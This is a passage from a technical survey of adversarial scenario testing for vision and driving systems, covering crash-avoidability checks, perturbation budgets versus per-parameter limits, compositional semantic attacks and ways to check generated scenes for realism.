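|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
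| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

The reference driver would also have crashed in more than 90% of STRIVE's crash scenes, so a crash rate based on those scenes would mostly measure how aggressive the other vehicle was.

The result also depends on the choice of reference. For CARS, the share of crashes counted as avoidable was 79.7% with a Japanese driver model and 97.1% with a formula called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In 73.8% of cases, the crash was avoidable under all three references. The references respond only by braking, so they can count a crash as unavoidable when a driver could have avoided it by steering. This may partly explain why the avoidable share under the main reference fell to 57.5% at roundabouts.

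In tests of computer vision, the tester also has to check that the hazard was visible. The reference driver gets exact positions from the simulation, so it would brake for a black box on an unlit road that no person could see in time.

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a quicker check that needs no second run. They count a crash as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than:

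d = v²/(2a) + 1.5 m

Here v is the car's speed and a is a braking rate of 6.5 m/s². At 50 km/h, d is 16.3 metres. The formula leaves out reaction time, and a driver who needs one second to react would travel another 13.9 metres before braking. The check also counts free space to the side, even if it appears just before the impact. The check is therefore generous, and Ghazal and colleagues describe its thresholds as heuristic. It classified 40% of crashes as avoidable in one setup and 80% in another, where the tested car followed a different speed policy.

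### Keeping adversarial traffic close to real traffic

A crash can be avoidable and still involve a driver who behaves like nobody on the road. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation*, deal with this by combining physical rules with a limit on how far traffic may depart from what a generator has learned. Their method, OMEGA, steers an existing diffusion model that was trained on recorded traffic and generates the paths of all vehicles. At each denoising step, OMEGA takes the predicted paths x₀ and looks for better paths x:

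maximise λ·r(x) − c·‖x − x₀‖² subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ρ, h(x) = 0 and g(x) ≤ 0

The term r rewards smooth driving, and λ and c are weights. The condition h(x) = 0 requires each vehicle to move as a simple model of steering predicts. The condition g(x) ≤ 0 requires vehicles to stay on the road, roughly aligned with their lanes and apart from each other. The radius ρ shrinks as the noise disappears, so early steps can rearrange the traffic while later ones can only adjust it. In practice, the program enforces many of these rules through penalties, so some scenes break them.

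Li and colleagues call a scene valid if no vehicles collide, none leaves the road and all of them move in a feasible way. On the nuPlan driving dataset, the results per scene were:

| Source of the traffic | Collision | Vehicle off the road | All motion feasible | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 13.6% | 0.0% | 81.2% | 71.7% |
| Generator alone | 43.1% | 40.1% | 88.6% | 32.4% |
| Generator with OMEGA | 17.4% | 10.4% | 91.9% | 72.3% |
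| OMEGA without the closeness limit | 63.4% | 46.4% | 52.0% | 18.2% |

Without the limit on distance from x₀ (last row), fewer scenes were valid than with no guidance at all. The corrections probably pushed the paths too far from the training data for the generator to complete them sensibly. The method helped even more when the researchers required particular vehicles to reach chosen points, raising the share of valid scenes from 11% to 80%.

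In the adversarial version, one vehicle is controlled to leave the tested car as little room as possible within the same limits. The share of frames in which the car was less than three seconds from a collision rose from 2.2% in the recordings to 11.6%. All motion was feasible in 89% of these scenes, although in 16% a vehicle left the road. With a simple constant-velocity planner, crashes that were the planner's fault, which are the useful ones for testing, rose from 8% to 17% of scenes, while other crashes fell from 10% to 6%.

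The closeness limit has the same weakness as other constraints that rely on a trained generator. Wrong-way drivers exist, but recordings of ordinary traffic contain hardly any, so the limit will tend to exclude them.

### A box at the roadside

The following example applies these rules in order, using illustrative counts. A street scene is 40 metres long and 12 metres wide, with parked cars and a low wall. A program draws 1,000 random positions for an upright cardboard box, up to 3 metres above the ground. The tested car enters the scene at 50 km/h in a lane 3 metres wide.

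| Rule | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | – | 1,000 |
| No overlap with the ground, cars or wall | 140 | 860 |
| Support: lower each box until it touches something | 0 | 860 |
| Stability: simulate physics and remove boxes that slide or topple | 80 | 780 |
| Suitability: remove boxes on top of cars and the wall | 130 | 650 |
| Avoidability: remove boxes in the lane that are too close for the car to stop | 120 | 530 |

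The support rule removes nothing because it lowers floating boxes onto the surface below instead of rejecting them. If the program rejected every box with a gap of more than 1 cm beneath it, only about one in 300 would pass, leaving about 3 of the 860. But lowering the boxes also changes how often each position occurs. There is twice as much air above open ground as above a car roof 1.5 metres high, so twice as many boxes per square metre end up on the ground as on the roof, whereas rejection would leave the same density on both.

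Suitability is the only statistical rule in the table, and deleting 130 boxes is a crude way to apply it. People sometimes leave boxes on car roofs by mistake, so keeping these scenes at a low weight would be better.

The last row adds the distance travelled during a one-second reaction to the stopping distance above, giving about 30 metres. The first 30 metres of the lane make up 19% of the street's area, or roughly 120 of the 650 boxes. At 30 km/h, the car would need only about 15 metres, so the same rule would remove half as many boxes.

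### When rules are too strict or too loose

The real recordings in the OMEGA table failed the checks 28% of the time. On another dataset, Waymo, 11% failed. Rules this strict would delete many scenes that actually occurred. Some of these failures are measurement errors. Li and colleagues note that noise in the recordings can make two vehicles appear to overlap. Others may be real manoeuvres that exceeded the limits. For example, Xiao and colleagues' feasibility check allows 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, but tyres on a dry road can deliver more than twice that, so an emergency swerve would count as infeasible.

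If a single colliding vehicle invalidates a whole scene, testers will reject busy streets more often than empty ones, even though busy streets are often harder for a vision system. In the nuPlan recordings, only 0.4% of vehicles appeared to collide, but 13.6% of scenes failed under this rule.

Rules that are too loose cause the opposite problem, as STRIVE's crashes show. Engineers may spend time on failures that no system could have prevented, and a car trained on impossible scenes may learn to brake for things that never happen. But someone who replays a reported crash can at least notice that a vehicle jumped sideways or that nobody could have stopped in time.

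If an overly strict rule rejects a plausible scene, that scene never appears in the results, so the mistake goes unnoticed. Testers can catch some of these mistakes by recording which rule rejected each scene and inspecting a sample of the rejections. They can also run recordings of real traffic through the rules and, after setting aside failures caused by measurement errors, use the share that fails to estimate how much ordinary traffic the rules exclude. For rare events, they would need to reconstruct scenes from accident reports.

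## One global budget or a limit for each dimension

Real scenes change in several ways at once. On a winter evening, the sun is low, the road is wet and the next car may be parked at an angle. A tester who has set limits on pose, light, weather and placement still has to decide how much combined change to allow. The definition borrowed from pixel attacks uses a global budget, a single number that limits the total size of the change. The main alternative is a per-dimension limit, a separate allowed range for each scene parameter.

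Jain and colleagues had doubts about the single norm in their definition. In a footnote, they wrote that "the semantic parameter space is not homogeneous" and that one function might not be able to measure distance in it. They wrote that the norm should also approximate human perception.

### A budget that depends on the units

Suppose a car can turn and move sideways, and the tester limits the Euclidean length of the combined change to 0.5. With angles in radians and distances in metres, the car can turn by up to 28.6 degrees or shift by up to 50 cm. If the tester measures distances in centimetres instead, the same budget allows a shift of only 0.5 cm, while the maximum turn stays the same.

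The first version is a poor limit too. A car 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 85 cm to spare on each side. It can turn by about 24 degrees before its corners cross the lines. The budget of 0.5 therefore allows turns that take the car out of its lane but rules out shifts of 50 to 85 cm that would keep it inside.

Jain and colleagues gave each parameter its own step size. One of their attacks also had separate bounds, 0.05 for moving the points of a 3D model and 1.0 for pose when the target was the classifier VGG-16. For ResNet-50, they raised the pose bound to 3.0. If these bounds are in radians, like the ranges they used for random sampling, the camera could turn by 57 degrees for VGG-16 and 172 degrees for ResNet-50. The attack lowered accuracy to 66% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50, but we can't tell from these scores which model is more robust,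 because the pose bound was three times as large for ResNet-50.

### Four shapes for the feasible set

The common designs differ in how they combine the changes π₁ to πₙ in the n scene parameters:

| Design | Condition | What the tester has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| One norm ball | √(π₁² + … + πₙ²) ≤ ε | One number, and the units |
| Ball after rescaling | √((π₁/s₁)² + … + (πₙ/sₙ)²) ≤ 1 | A scale sᵢ for each parameter |
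| Box | −sᵢ ≤ πᵢ ≤ sᵢ for every i | A range for each parameter |
| Correlated set | ‖Ωπ‖ ≤ ε | A matrix Ω, which sets the scales and the links between parameters |

Rescaling solves the units problem, because dividing metres by metres leaves a plain number. But every parameter then needs a scale, and a scale of 10 degrees for pitch means pitch can change by up to 10 degrees if nothing else changes. A sensible global budget therefore already contains a limit for each dimension. The remaining question is how much the parameters can change together.

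In a ball, the parameters share one budget, so a car rotated as far as the budget allows can't also shift. In a box, each parameter can reach its own limit regardless of the others' values. AdvDreamer's six pose ranges form a box. MIRAGE's bound on its latent codes is also a box, but with the same limit for every dimension.

The difference between the ball and the box grows with the number of parameters. In two dimensions, a ball fills 79% of the box around it, but in six dimensions it fills only 8%. The corners of the six-dimensional box lie √6 ≈ 2.45 half-widths from the centre. A random draw from the box is typically about 1.4 half-widths from the centre, so most draws fall outside the ball. Enlarging the ball until it reaches the corners would let a single parameter go 2.45 times beyond its own limit. With AdvDreamer's pitch range of 20 degrees either way, pitch could then reach 49 degrees.

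A box describes physically independent parameters better than a ball does. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), Theau and Ducoffe tested a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera's view of the runway. They varied the aircraft's roll and the image's contrast. A gust that rolls the aircraft doesn't reduce glare from the sun, so there is no physical basis for a ball, which would allow less glare the further the aircraft rolls.

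Each range in the box still needs a source. Theau and Ducoffe based their roll range on flight dynamics: up to 5 degrees for light turbulence, 10 to 15 degrees for heavy turbulence or tight manoeuvres, and an upper limit of 30 degrees, which airliners rarely exceed in standard operations. They give no comparable source for contrast.

Their box also leaves out height. In a 30-degree bank, the tip of a 17-metre wing drops 8.5 metres, so the roll limit has to shrink as the aircraft nears the ground. This joint constraint would matter for their results, because the system was most sensitive at close range. Within about 2,600 metres of the runway, rolls of around 15 degrees were enough to make the system fail on at least 90% of images, compared with around 30 degrees further out.

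### Parameters that move together

The correlated set is useful when two parameters usually change together, such as rain intensity and the wetness of the road. Suppose a tester measures both in standard deviations from their averages, and their correlation is 0.8. The change (1, 1) means more rain and a wetter road, while (1, −1) means more rain and a drier road. A box with limits of ±1 includes both changes, and a Euclidean ball centered on the averages can't separate them because they have the same length.

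Mahalanobis distance separates them by taking the correlation into account. If Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each parameter varies and how closely each pair moves together, the Mahalanobis length of a change π is:

m = √(πᵀΣ⁻¹π)

The change (1, 1) has an m of 1.05, and (1, −1) has an m of 3.16. A limit of 2 on m would allow the first and exclude the second. If the data are Gaussian, (1, −1) is about 85 times less likely than (1, 1).

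This condition is equivalent to ‖Ωπ‖ ≤ ε if ΩᵀΩ = Σ⁻¹. In the example, a suitable Ω has the rows (5/3, −4/3) and (0, 1). It maps (1, 1) to (1/3, 1), which has a Euclidean length of 1.05, and (1, −1) to (3, −1), which has a Euclidean length of 3.16.

### What the evidence on correlated limits covers

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) ran the main experiments with this design in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, using malware, credit applications and spam accounts, not images. They chose the design because an attacker can't freely change every feature of a file, and because some features, such as the size and duration of a loan, are linked.

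They used adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the worst allowed change to each training example and trains the model to classify the result correctly. They trained one set of models against changes δ in a plain ball, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and others against changes with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, choosing ε so that the average Euclidean size of the changes was about the same for both. They then attacked the models with methods from other studies and measured how many of the altered malware files, bad loans or spam accounts each model still detected.

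| Data | Ordinary training | Plain ball | Correlated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 73% | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| PDF malware | 11.1% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Credit applications | 60% | 66.4% | 69.0% |
| Spam accounts | 17.5% | 58.3% | 67.9% |

The correlated set in this table uses the covariance of the harmless or creditworthy examples, which an attacker would try to imitate. Where the study tested several sizes of change, the table shows a size at which this set had its largest advantage. At other sizes the advantage was often a point or less, and on spam it was once slightly negative.

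Erdemir and colleagues had already standardised each feature to a standard deviation of 1, so their plain ball is a ball after rescaling. Their comparison therefore measures what correlations add after differences in units are removed, and it does not test boxes.

They also tried a simpler limit on the Windows malware, which allowed no change to any feature that the attacks could not affect. This did better than the correlated set at every size except the smallest, where the two were almost equal. At the largest size it caught 95.8% of the altered files, compared with 89.0% for the correlated set. It had an unfair advantage because the team knew which features the test attacks would alter, but the result suggests that a few correct per-dimension limits, based on which features an attack can change, can work better than a full covariance matrix.

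Applying any of this to scenes is an inference, because the study included no rendered scenes. Scene parameters resemble the features of a loan application more than pixels, since they have different units and some of them are linked. But a covariance matrix suits some scene parameters badly. For example, under a Gaussian fitted to the roll of mostly upright cars, a roll of 45 degrees, at which no car can balance, would be more likely than 90 degrees, which is a car on its side. A covariance matrix for six parameters also has 21 distinct entries to estimate, and few datasets record rain, wetness, pose and light together.

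### From density to a limit, and back

Erdemir and colleagues link their limit to likelihood through a theorem about Gaussian data. They call an example γ-consistent if its probability density is at least γ. For a Gaussian centred on zero, the log of the density at δ is:

log f(δ) = C − m²/2

Here m is the Mahalanobis length of δ, and C is the log of the density at the centre, where it is highest. The density is therefore at least γ exactly when C − m²/2 ≥ log γ, which rearranges to:

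m ≤ √(2C − 2 log γ)

To guarantee a density of at least γ for every allowed change, ε must be at most √(2C − 2 log γ). The theorem as printed has this inequality reversed.

In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the printed inequality could lead a tester to allow changes whose density is below γ. The density at the centre is 0.265. If γ is 0.05, the right-hand side is 1.83, so ε can be at most 1.83. A limit of 4 would satisfy the printed inequality, but it would admit the change (1, −1), whose density is only 0.0018. In the proof, γ is the lowest density in the allowed set, so the two sides are equal and the direction of the inequality doesn't matter. The paper still correctly concludes that shorter Mahalanobis lengths make examples more consistent, and its experiments don't depend on the inequality.

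A more serious problem for scenes is that the formula measures the change rather than the resulting scene. The change equals the resulting scene's offset from the average only if the original scene is exactly average. Suppose the original scene is already very rainy and very wet, at (2, 2). The change (1, 1) is short, but it leads to (3, 3), which is 3.16 from the average and as unlikely as the combination of more rain and a drier road. A limit of 2 would also forbid changing a strange scene at (1, −1) into an average one, because that change has length 3.16. To limit how unlikely the changed scene θ + π can be, a tester should measure its distance from the average scene.

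The paper's realism check also provides little independent support. Among 1,660 altered spam accounts, the average squared Mahalanobis length was 2.1 for the plain ball and 1.28 for the correlated set. The search over the correlated set had to keep this quantity small, so a lower value was to be expected.

### Separate ranges in combination

The best-known study of separate ranges on images is *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022), by Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues. Their attack applies up to five semantic changes to a photograph, one after another. It can shift hue anywhere on the colour wheel, multiply saturation and contrast by 0.7 to 1.3, shift brightness by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rotate the picture by up to 10 degrees either way. It searches for each value with gradient steps and clips the value to its range. It can also add ordinary pixel noise as a sixth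 change.

These ranges form a box, so every change can be at its limit at the same time. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier, an architecture from 2015, still recognised as the team added one change after another:

| Changes allowed | Ordinary training | Generalized adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8% | 48.2% |
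| The above and rotation | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| The above and brightness | 25.8% | 42.2% |
| All five semantic changes | 21.1% | 38.9% |
| All five and pixel noise | 0.0% | 11.8% |

The team's defence, generalized adversarial training, trains the classifier on the combined changes. It lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 16 points and didn't help when only hue could change, but it helped a lot when several changes were combined. A classifier trained only against pixel noise scored 62.4% on unaltered photographs and 9.0% under the five semantic changes, which is worse than ordinary training.

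The order of the changes also matters. Accuracy with ordinary training was 20.6% when the search could choose the order and 31.2% when the order was random. This can happen because the order affects the final pixel values. If a pixel starts at 0.5, adding 0.2 and then multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.91, but multiplying first gives 0.85. The gap of 0.06 is almost four times the largest pixel noise that Hsiung and colleagues allowed on ImageNet.

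In a real scene, the order is fixed. Light reaches a surface, the surface reflects it, and the camera then sets the exposure and processes the image. A search that can rearrange these steps can produce combinations that no physical process could, so part of the extra damage comes from those combinations. If a renderer receives all the scene parameters together, there is no order to search.

The box also allows several changes to reach their limits together, at its corners. At a contrast of 1.3, every pixel above 0.77 turns fully white. At a brightness of +0.2, the same happens above 0.8. If brightness is raised first and contrast second, the threshold falls to 0.57, and a pale car or a sunlit sign can lose all its detail. Each range looks mild on its own, but together they may erase what a person needs to understand the scene.

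Jain and colleagues found, by contrast, that combined changes hurt the model far more than the effects of the single changes would suggest. They altered rendered street scenes to fool SqueezeDet, an object detector. Its mean average precision was 99.4 on the unaltered scenes, 99.2 after they moved the cars, 98.2 after they turned them and 98.7 after they changed their shape. It fell to 82.0 when they both moved and turned the cars, and to 65.9 when they made all three changes.

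Testing one parameter at a time would have missed this, but testing every combination is rarely possible. *AdvScene* (2026), a method for testing printed patches in reconstructed scenes, varies nine properties of the view, such as yaw, elevation and focal scale. It tries 91 values of each with three variants, for a total of 2,457 images per scene. A full grid would contain about 4 × 10¹⁷ combinations. The study found that some properties affect the patches much more than others, which could help a tester decide which combinations to search first.

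Two studies adjusted their ranges to account for combinations. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, used the same five ranges but let the attack repeat a change. They divided the range to keep the total within bounds, so two rotations of up to 5 degrees replace one of up to 10. Dividing the range equally works for angles because they add, but saturation factors multiply. Two factors of 1.15 give 1.32, slightly over the limit of 1.3, so the correct limit for each is the square root of 1.3, or 1.14.

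On ImageNet, repeating rotation and saturation raised the attack's success rate from 23.8% to 35.5%. Two rotations of up to 5 degrees each cover the same angles as one of up to 10, so a wider range of angles can't explain the increase. The extra steps may have helped the search, or rotating the picture twice may have blurred it.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, combined blur, a patch, a distortion and pixel noise in a single attack on a traffic sign classifier, and reduced the limit on each to avoid changing the sign's meaning. The undefended classifier recognised 12.7% of the signs under the combined attack, but only 1.6% under the distortion alone at its full limit. The reduced limits therefore made the four changes together weaker than the distortion alone. A shared budget has the same effect, so a score for combined changes can't replace the scores for single ones.

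### The case for one number

A global measure has advantages. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) distinguishes two questions about robustness: how badly a model can perform within a given budget, and how large a budget is needed to cause a given loss. With a single budget, each question has one answer, and a curve of accuracy against budget shows both. The second question has many answers when there are six separate ranges, because a large turn with a small shift may do as much damage as a small turn with a large shift.

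A box can provide such a curve too. The tester fixes the proportions of the box and multiplies every range by the same factor t:

−t·sᵢ ≤ πᵢ ≤ t·sᵢ for every i

Theau and Ducoffe similarly widened both of their ranges in steps, from 2 degrees of roll with contrast between 0.9 and 1.1, up to 30 degrees with contrast between 0.4 and 2.5. At the widest setting, the estimated position was more than a kilometre off on nearly all images. This gives a single curve in which every point corresponds to flight conditions that a pilot would recognise. The curve depends on the chosen proportions between the two ranges, so the tester has to report them.

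A single number makes results comparable only if they use the same shape and scales, which limits another common argument for using one. Erdemir and colleagues tried to prove that a spam detector would withstand every change of size ε = 0.3. For the same trained model and the same ε, the proof succeeded on 35% of spam accounts with the plain ball and on 80% with the correlated set.

Separate ranges don't guarantee comparable results either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) draws saturation and contrast factors from 0.1 to 1.9, a range three times as wide as the one used by Hsiung and colleagues. But because the ranges are published, readers can see the difference and rerun a test with the narrower one.

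The strongest reason to use a global measure is that it caps the total change, but whether a cap makes sense depends on what the tester means by plausible. If plausible means physically possible, independent parameters don't need a cap, because a steep bank, thick haze and a dirty lens can occur together. If it means within an attacker's reach, they don't need one either, provided the attacker can make each change without giving up another.

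For excluding unlikely scenes, however, a global budget works better, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. If six independent parameters each spend 5% of the time in their extreme range, all six are extreme together about once in 64 million scenes. A ball in units of standard deviations describes this well. For independent Gaussian parameters, it contains exactly the scenes above a certain probability density, and the Mahalanobis set does the same for correlated Gaussian parameters.

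The radius of that ball has to grow with the number of parameters. For one parameter, a limit of 2 standard deviations covers 95% of ordinary scenes. In six dimensions, a ball with the same radius covers only 32%, because many small deviations add up to a large total. To cover 95%, the radius has to be 3.55. A tester who keeps adding parameters without increasing the radius will therefore exclude more and more ordinary scenes without noticing.

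Label preservation can also justify a cap, as the white-out from brightness and contrast shows, but the right cap may differ from image to image. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), a study of how vision-language models and people name unfamiliar objects, applies 11 kinds of change in repeated steps. It sets the number of steps separately for each image because some changes stop having any further effect. The paper reports an inspection of 100 heavily changed examples, 18 of which were found to be noisy or otherwise undesirable.

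Recent work on pixel attacks uses both kinds of limit together. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) limits the average change over the image and sets a separate maximum for each pixel value. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) keeps the total budget fixed and varies the maximum for any one value, to test whether an attack still works when it has to spread out its changes. The study clips finished attacks only as a control, because the search can't redistribute its changes after clipping. For scenes, the limits must also apply during the search, because trimming the results afterwards would make the attack look weaker than it is.

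Adding a cap to an existing limit can also make training less effective. Erdemir and colleagues trained one spam detector against changes that had to satisfy both the correlated limit and a cap on total size. In one comparison, it caught 48% of altered accounts, while a detector trained with the correlated limit alone caught 62% and one trained with the plain ball caught 31%. They explain that the strict cap reduced the effect of the correlated limit.

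### Setting the limits in order

It therefore makes sense to set the ranges first, then the joint constraints, and to cap the total only if something still requires it. In the example of the car in its lane, the requirement is physical possibility, and the rule is that the car has to stay inside the lines.

The first step sets a range for each parameter while the others stay at their starting values. A car in the centre of the lane can shift up to 85 cm or turn up to 24 degrees either way. Every range needs a unit and a source, and these ranges come from the dimensions of the car and the lane. The ranges should apply to the car's final position and angle, so that they also hold for a car that starts off-centre.

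The second step adds the joint constraint. A turned car takes up more of the lane's width, so the permitted shift depends on the angle. For a turn of ψ degrees in either direction, the shift x in metres has to satisfy:

|x| + 0.9·cos ψ + 2.25·sin ψ ≤ 1.75

| Turn | Largest shift that stays in the lane | Shift allowed by the box | Shift allowed by the rescaled ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 85 cm | 85 cm | 85 cm |
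| 10° | 47 cm | 85 cm | 78 cm |
| 20° | 13 cm | 85 cm | 49 cm |

The rule removes about half of the box. A cap on the total would be a poor substitute, because the rescaled ball still lets the car cross the line at 10 and 20 degrees. A ball small enough to prevent this would also exclude harmless shifts by a car that hasn't turned.

Many joint constraints have this form, including the placement rules that keep objects from overlapping. Others are equations, which can remove a parameter from the search, as the skylight model did with the colour of daylight. If there is no formula but there are records, a covariance matrix can express the link, as long as the data form a single cluster. Sometimes the records cover each change separately but not the combination. For this case, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trained one image generator on changes of brightness and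 another on changes of contrast, then applied both. This is practical, but neither generator can learn a link between the two changes from such data.

Before adding an overall cap, the tester should render the most extreme combinations that the existing limits still allow and show them to people. If people can still tell what the scene shows and the requirement is physical possibility, no cap is necessary. If they can't, a rule that targets the cause is better than an overall cap. For brightness and contrast, that rule could limit the share of fully white pixels.

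A cap on the total change across parameters is appropriate when the scenes must be likely and the tester has data on how the parameters vary. The tester should then measure the cap in standard deviations and set it to include the required share of ordinary scenes. Running the search both with and without the cap is also useful, because comparing the results shows how many failures need several unusual conditions at once.

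## Checking whether a generated scene is realistic

Even well-chosen limits let some bad scenes through. A joint constraint may be missing, or the renderer may draw a permitted scene badly. A search for model errors can even favour badly drawn scenes, as AdvDreamer's did without its naturalness network. The tester therefore has to check the scenes that come out, and it makes sense to run the cheapest checks first:

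| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on the scene parameters | Overlap, missing support, instability | Faults in the rendered image |
| Perceptual metrics | Distance from a reference image or set of images | Whether the change is possible |
| Human ratings | Unnatural images, changed labels | Subtle physical errors, how often a scene occurs |
| VLM judges | Obvious faults, across many images | Many physical violations, depending on the model and prompt |
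| Search in real footage | Whether the failure happens in ordinary use | Rare scenes and those an attacker would have to create |
| Physical reproduction | Whether the failure survives real light and a real camera | How often the scene occurs |

### Physics checks and good looks

Ying, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScIntBench*, checked 3D rooms from 14 generation systems, with 50 rooms from each. Their rules for a room at rest are:

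- Collision: two objects fail if they still intersect after a 5 mm separation test.
- Bounds: an object fails if less than 99% of the points sampled on its surface lie above the floor.
- Support: GPT-5.6 decides from images whether an object should rest on the ground, another object, a wall or the ceiling, and a program then tests for contact.
- Stability: after 120 steps of simulated gravity, an object fails if it has moved more than 20 cm or turned more than 8 degrees.

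The support check is essential because a table hovering in the middle of a room passes the first two checks. A plate that starts 15 cm above a table can pass the stability check because it falls less than 20 cm.

GPT-5.6 also gave each room a realism score from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore texture and lighting. This makes it possible to test whether rooms that look realistic also obey physics. The table shows the averages for six systems:

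| System | Realism | Collision rate | Correct support | Stable under gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.1 | 1.1% | 94% | 92% |
| SceneSmith | 6.8 | 8.4% | 94% | 72% |
| Codex | 6.7 | 3.5% | 85% | 98% |
| SAGE | 4.9 | 0.7% | 77% | 98% |
| Holodeck | 4.6 | 13.5% | 34% | 54% |
| PhyScene | 2.6 | 41.1% | 23% | 95% |

Across all 14 systems, those with higher realism scores tend to have fewer collisions and better-supported objects. The rank correlations, calculated from the published averages, are about 0.75 and 0.77. The correlation between realism and stability is only 0.25, but the simulator could test rooms from just seven systems. SceneSmith has the second-highest realism score, yet more than a quarter of its objects moved or tipped over. SAGE's rooms look much less realistic than SceneSmith's but have the fewest collisions of any system.

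These are averages for whole systems, and a system that does well on one measure tends to do well on others, so the link may be weaker for individual rooms. GPT-5.6 was also told to consider whether positions and sizes were believable, so its score doesn't measure appearance alone. Ying and colleagues compared two of its other scores with human ratings, but not this one.

Seven of the systems produced rooms in which a simulated robot could not carry out any of the prescribed actions, such as opening a fridge. This makes the systems unsuitable for testing robots but matters little for still images, because a fridge whose door is fused shut looks like any other closed fridge.

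### LPIPS and FID

Rule checks need a 3D scene. If the tester has only images, perceptual metrics are the easiest to compute, but they measure distance from a reference, not plausibility.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced it and fitted it to human judgments of similarity, which it matched far better than older metrics did. Both images go through a classifier such as VGG16, and LPIPS compares the features inside the network. *AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses LPIPS to detect generated images, takes features from five layers. In the form given by *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022), the distance is:

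d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (Fₗₚ(x) − Fₗₚ(x₀))‖²

Here Fₗₚ(x) is the list of normalised features at position p in layer l, Hₗ × Wₗ is the number of positions in that layer, and wₗ contains the weights fitted to human judgments. A distance of zero means the features are identical.

LPIPS averages over positions, so a fault that covers 1% of the picture adds roughly a hundredth of what the same change would add if it covered the whole picture. An implausible change, such as a mug floating 3 cm above a table, can therefore produce a small distance, while a plausible one, such as overnight snow, produces a large distance. It is better to use LPIPS to compare only the regions that should have stayed the same, where a large distance means that the generator altered them.

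FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of images. A network called Inception turns every image into a list of 2,048 features, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these features in the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) can't judge a single image, and estimating its covariance matrices takes thousands of images. The choice of reference set also matters, since real photographs of snowy streets would score badly against real photographs of sunny ones.

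Nachmias, Fried and Shamir (2022), in *Prediction of Scene Plausibility*, tested whether FID can detect impossible arrangements. They rendered ordinary rooms and rooms where they had made objects float, overlap or otherwise look wrong, then compared sets of 4,300 images with no rooms in common. The FID was 38.6 between two ordinary sets and 38.8 or 39.3 between an ordinary set and an altered one, so it barely distinguished altered rooms from ordinary ones.

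### A predictor trained on broken scenes

In the same study, Nachmias and colleagues trained models to recognise implausible scenes directly. They define plausibility as the probability of encountering a scene in the real physical world. They started with 65 rooms designed by people and made them implausible in six ways: lifting objects into the air, pushing them into each other, tipping them into odd poses, resizing them, moving them to unusual places or turning them to face the wrong way. This gave more than 36,000 images, including about 9,000 of rooms without these faults.

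The image classifiers ResNet and ViT separated plausible from implausible images with 69% and 67% accuracy on rooms they had not seen in training. Guessing would give 50%. CRTNet, a network designed to use an object's surroundings, reached 77%, but it also received the locations of the altered objects. People reached 92%. A tester usually knows which object an attack has changed, so CRTNet's result is more relevant. All three models date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

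The study's plausibility score does not match its definition. Real probabilities were too hard to measure, so the score is 1 minus the share of the image covered by the altered objects' bounding boxes. A flying plate that covers 2% of the image scores 0.98, although the scene is impossible. A sofa that faces the wall scores only 0.60 because it covers 40% of the image, even though someone may well have placed it that way. The yes-or-no version of the predictor avoids this problem, but it has learned only six kinds of fault, which do not include wrong shadows or reflections.

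### Asking people

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the larger user studies of altered photographs. Its colour attack uses a network that colours black-and-white pictures. The attack tends to keep colours the network predicts with high confidence, such as the grey of a road, and change those that could vary, such as an umbrella's. The texture attack adds texture from a photograph of another class.

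For each attack, workers judged 600 pairs of images, each made up of one of 200 altered photographs and one of the 200 originals. They saw each pair for three seconds and then chose the more realistic image. At least 10 workers judged each pair, each worker could do up to five rounds, and 598 workers took part in total. An attack's score is the share of times workers chose the altered image, so 0.5 means they couldn't tell the difference.

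| Attack | Average largest change to a pixel value (0 to 1) | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack, small | 0.05 | 0.497 |
| Pixel attack, large | 0.35 | 0.332 |
| Colour attack, preserving 2 colour groups | 0.49 | 0.437 |
| Colour attack, preserving 8 colour groups | 0.43 | 0.476 |
| Texture attack, standard setting | 0.20 | 0.433 |
| Texture attack, strongest setting | 0.32 | 0.406 |

If people notice the alteration in a fraction d of the pairs and guess in the rest, the score is (1 − d)/2. A score of 0.476 therefore means they noticed it in about 5% of pairs, and 0.332 means about 34%. The colour attack made larger changes than the large pixel attack but looked much more natural.

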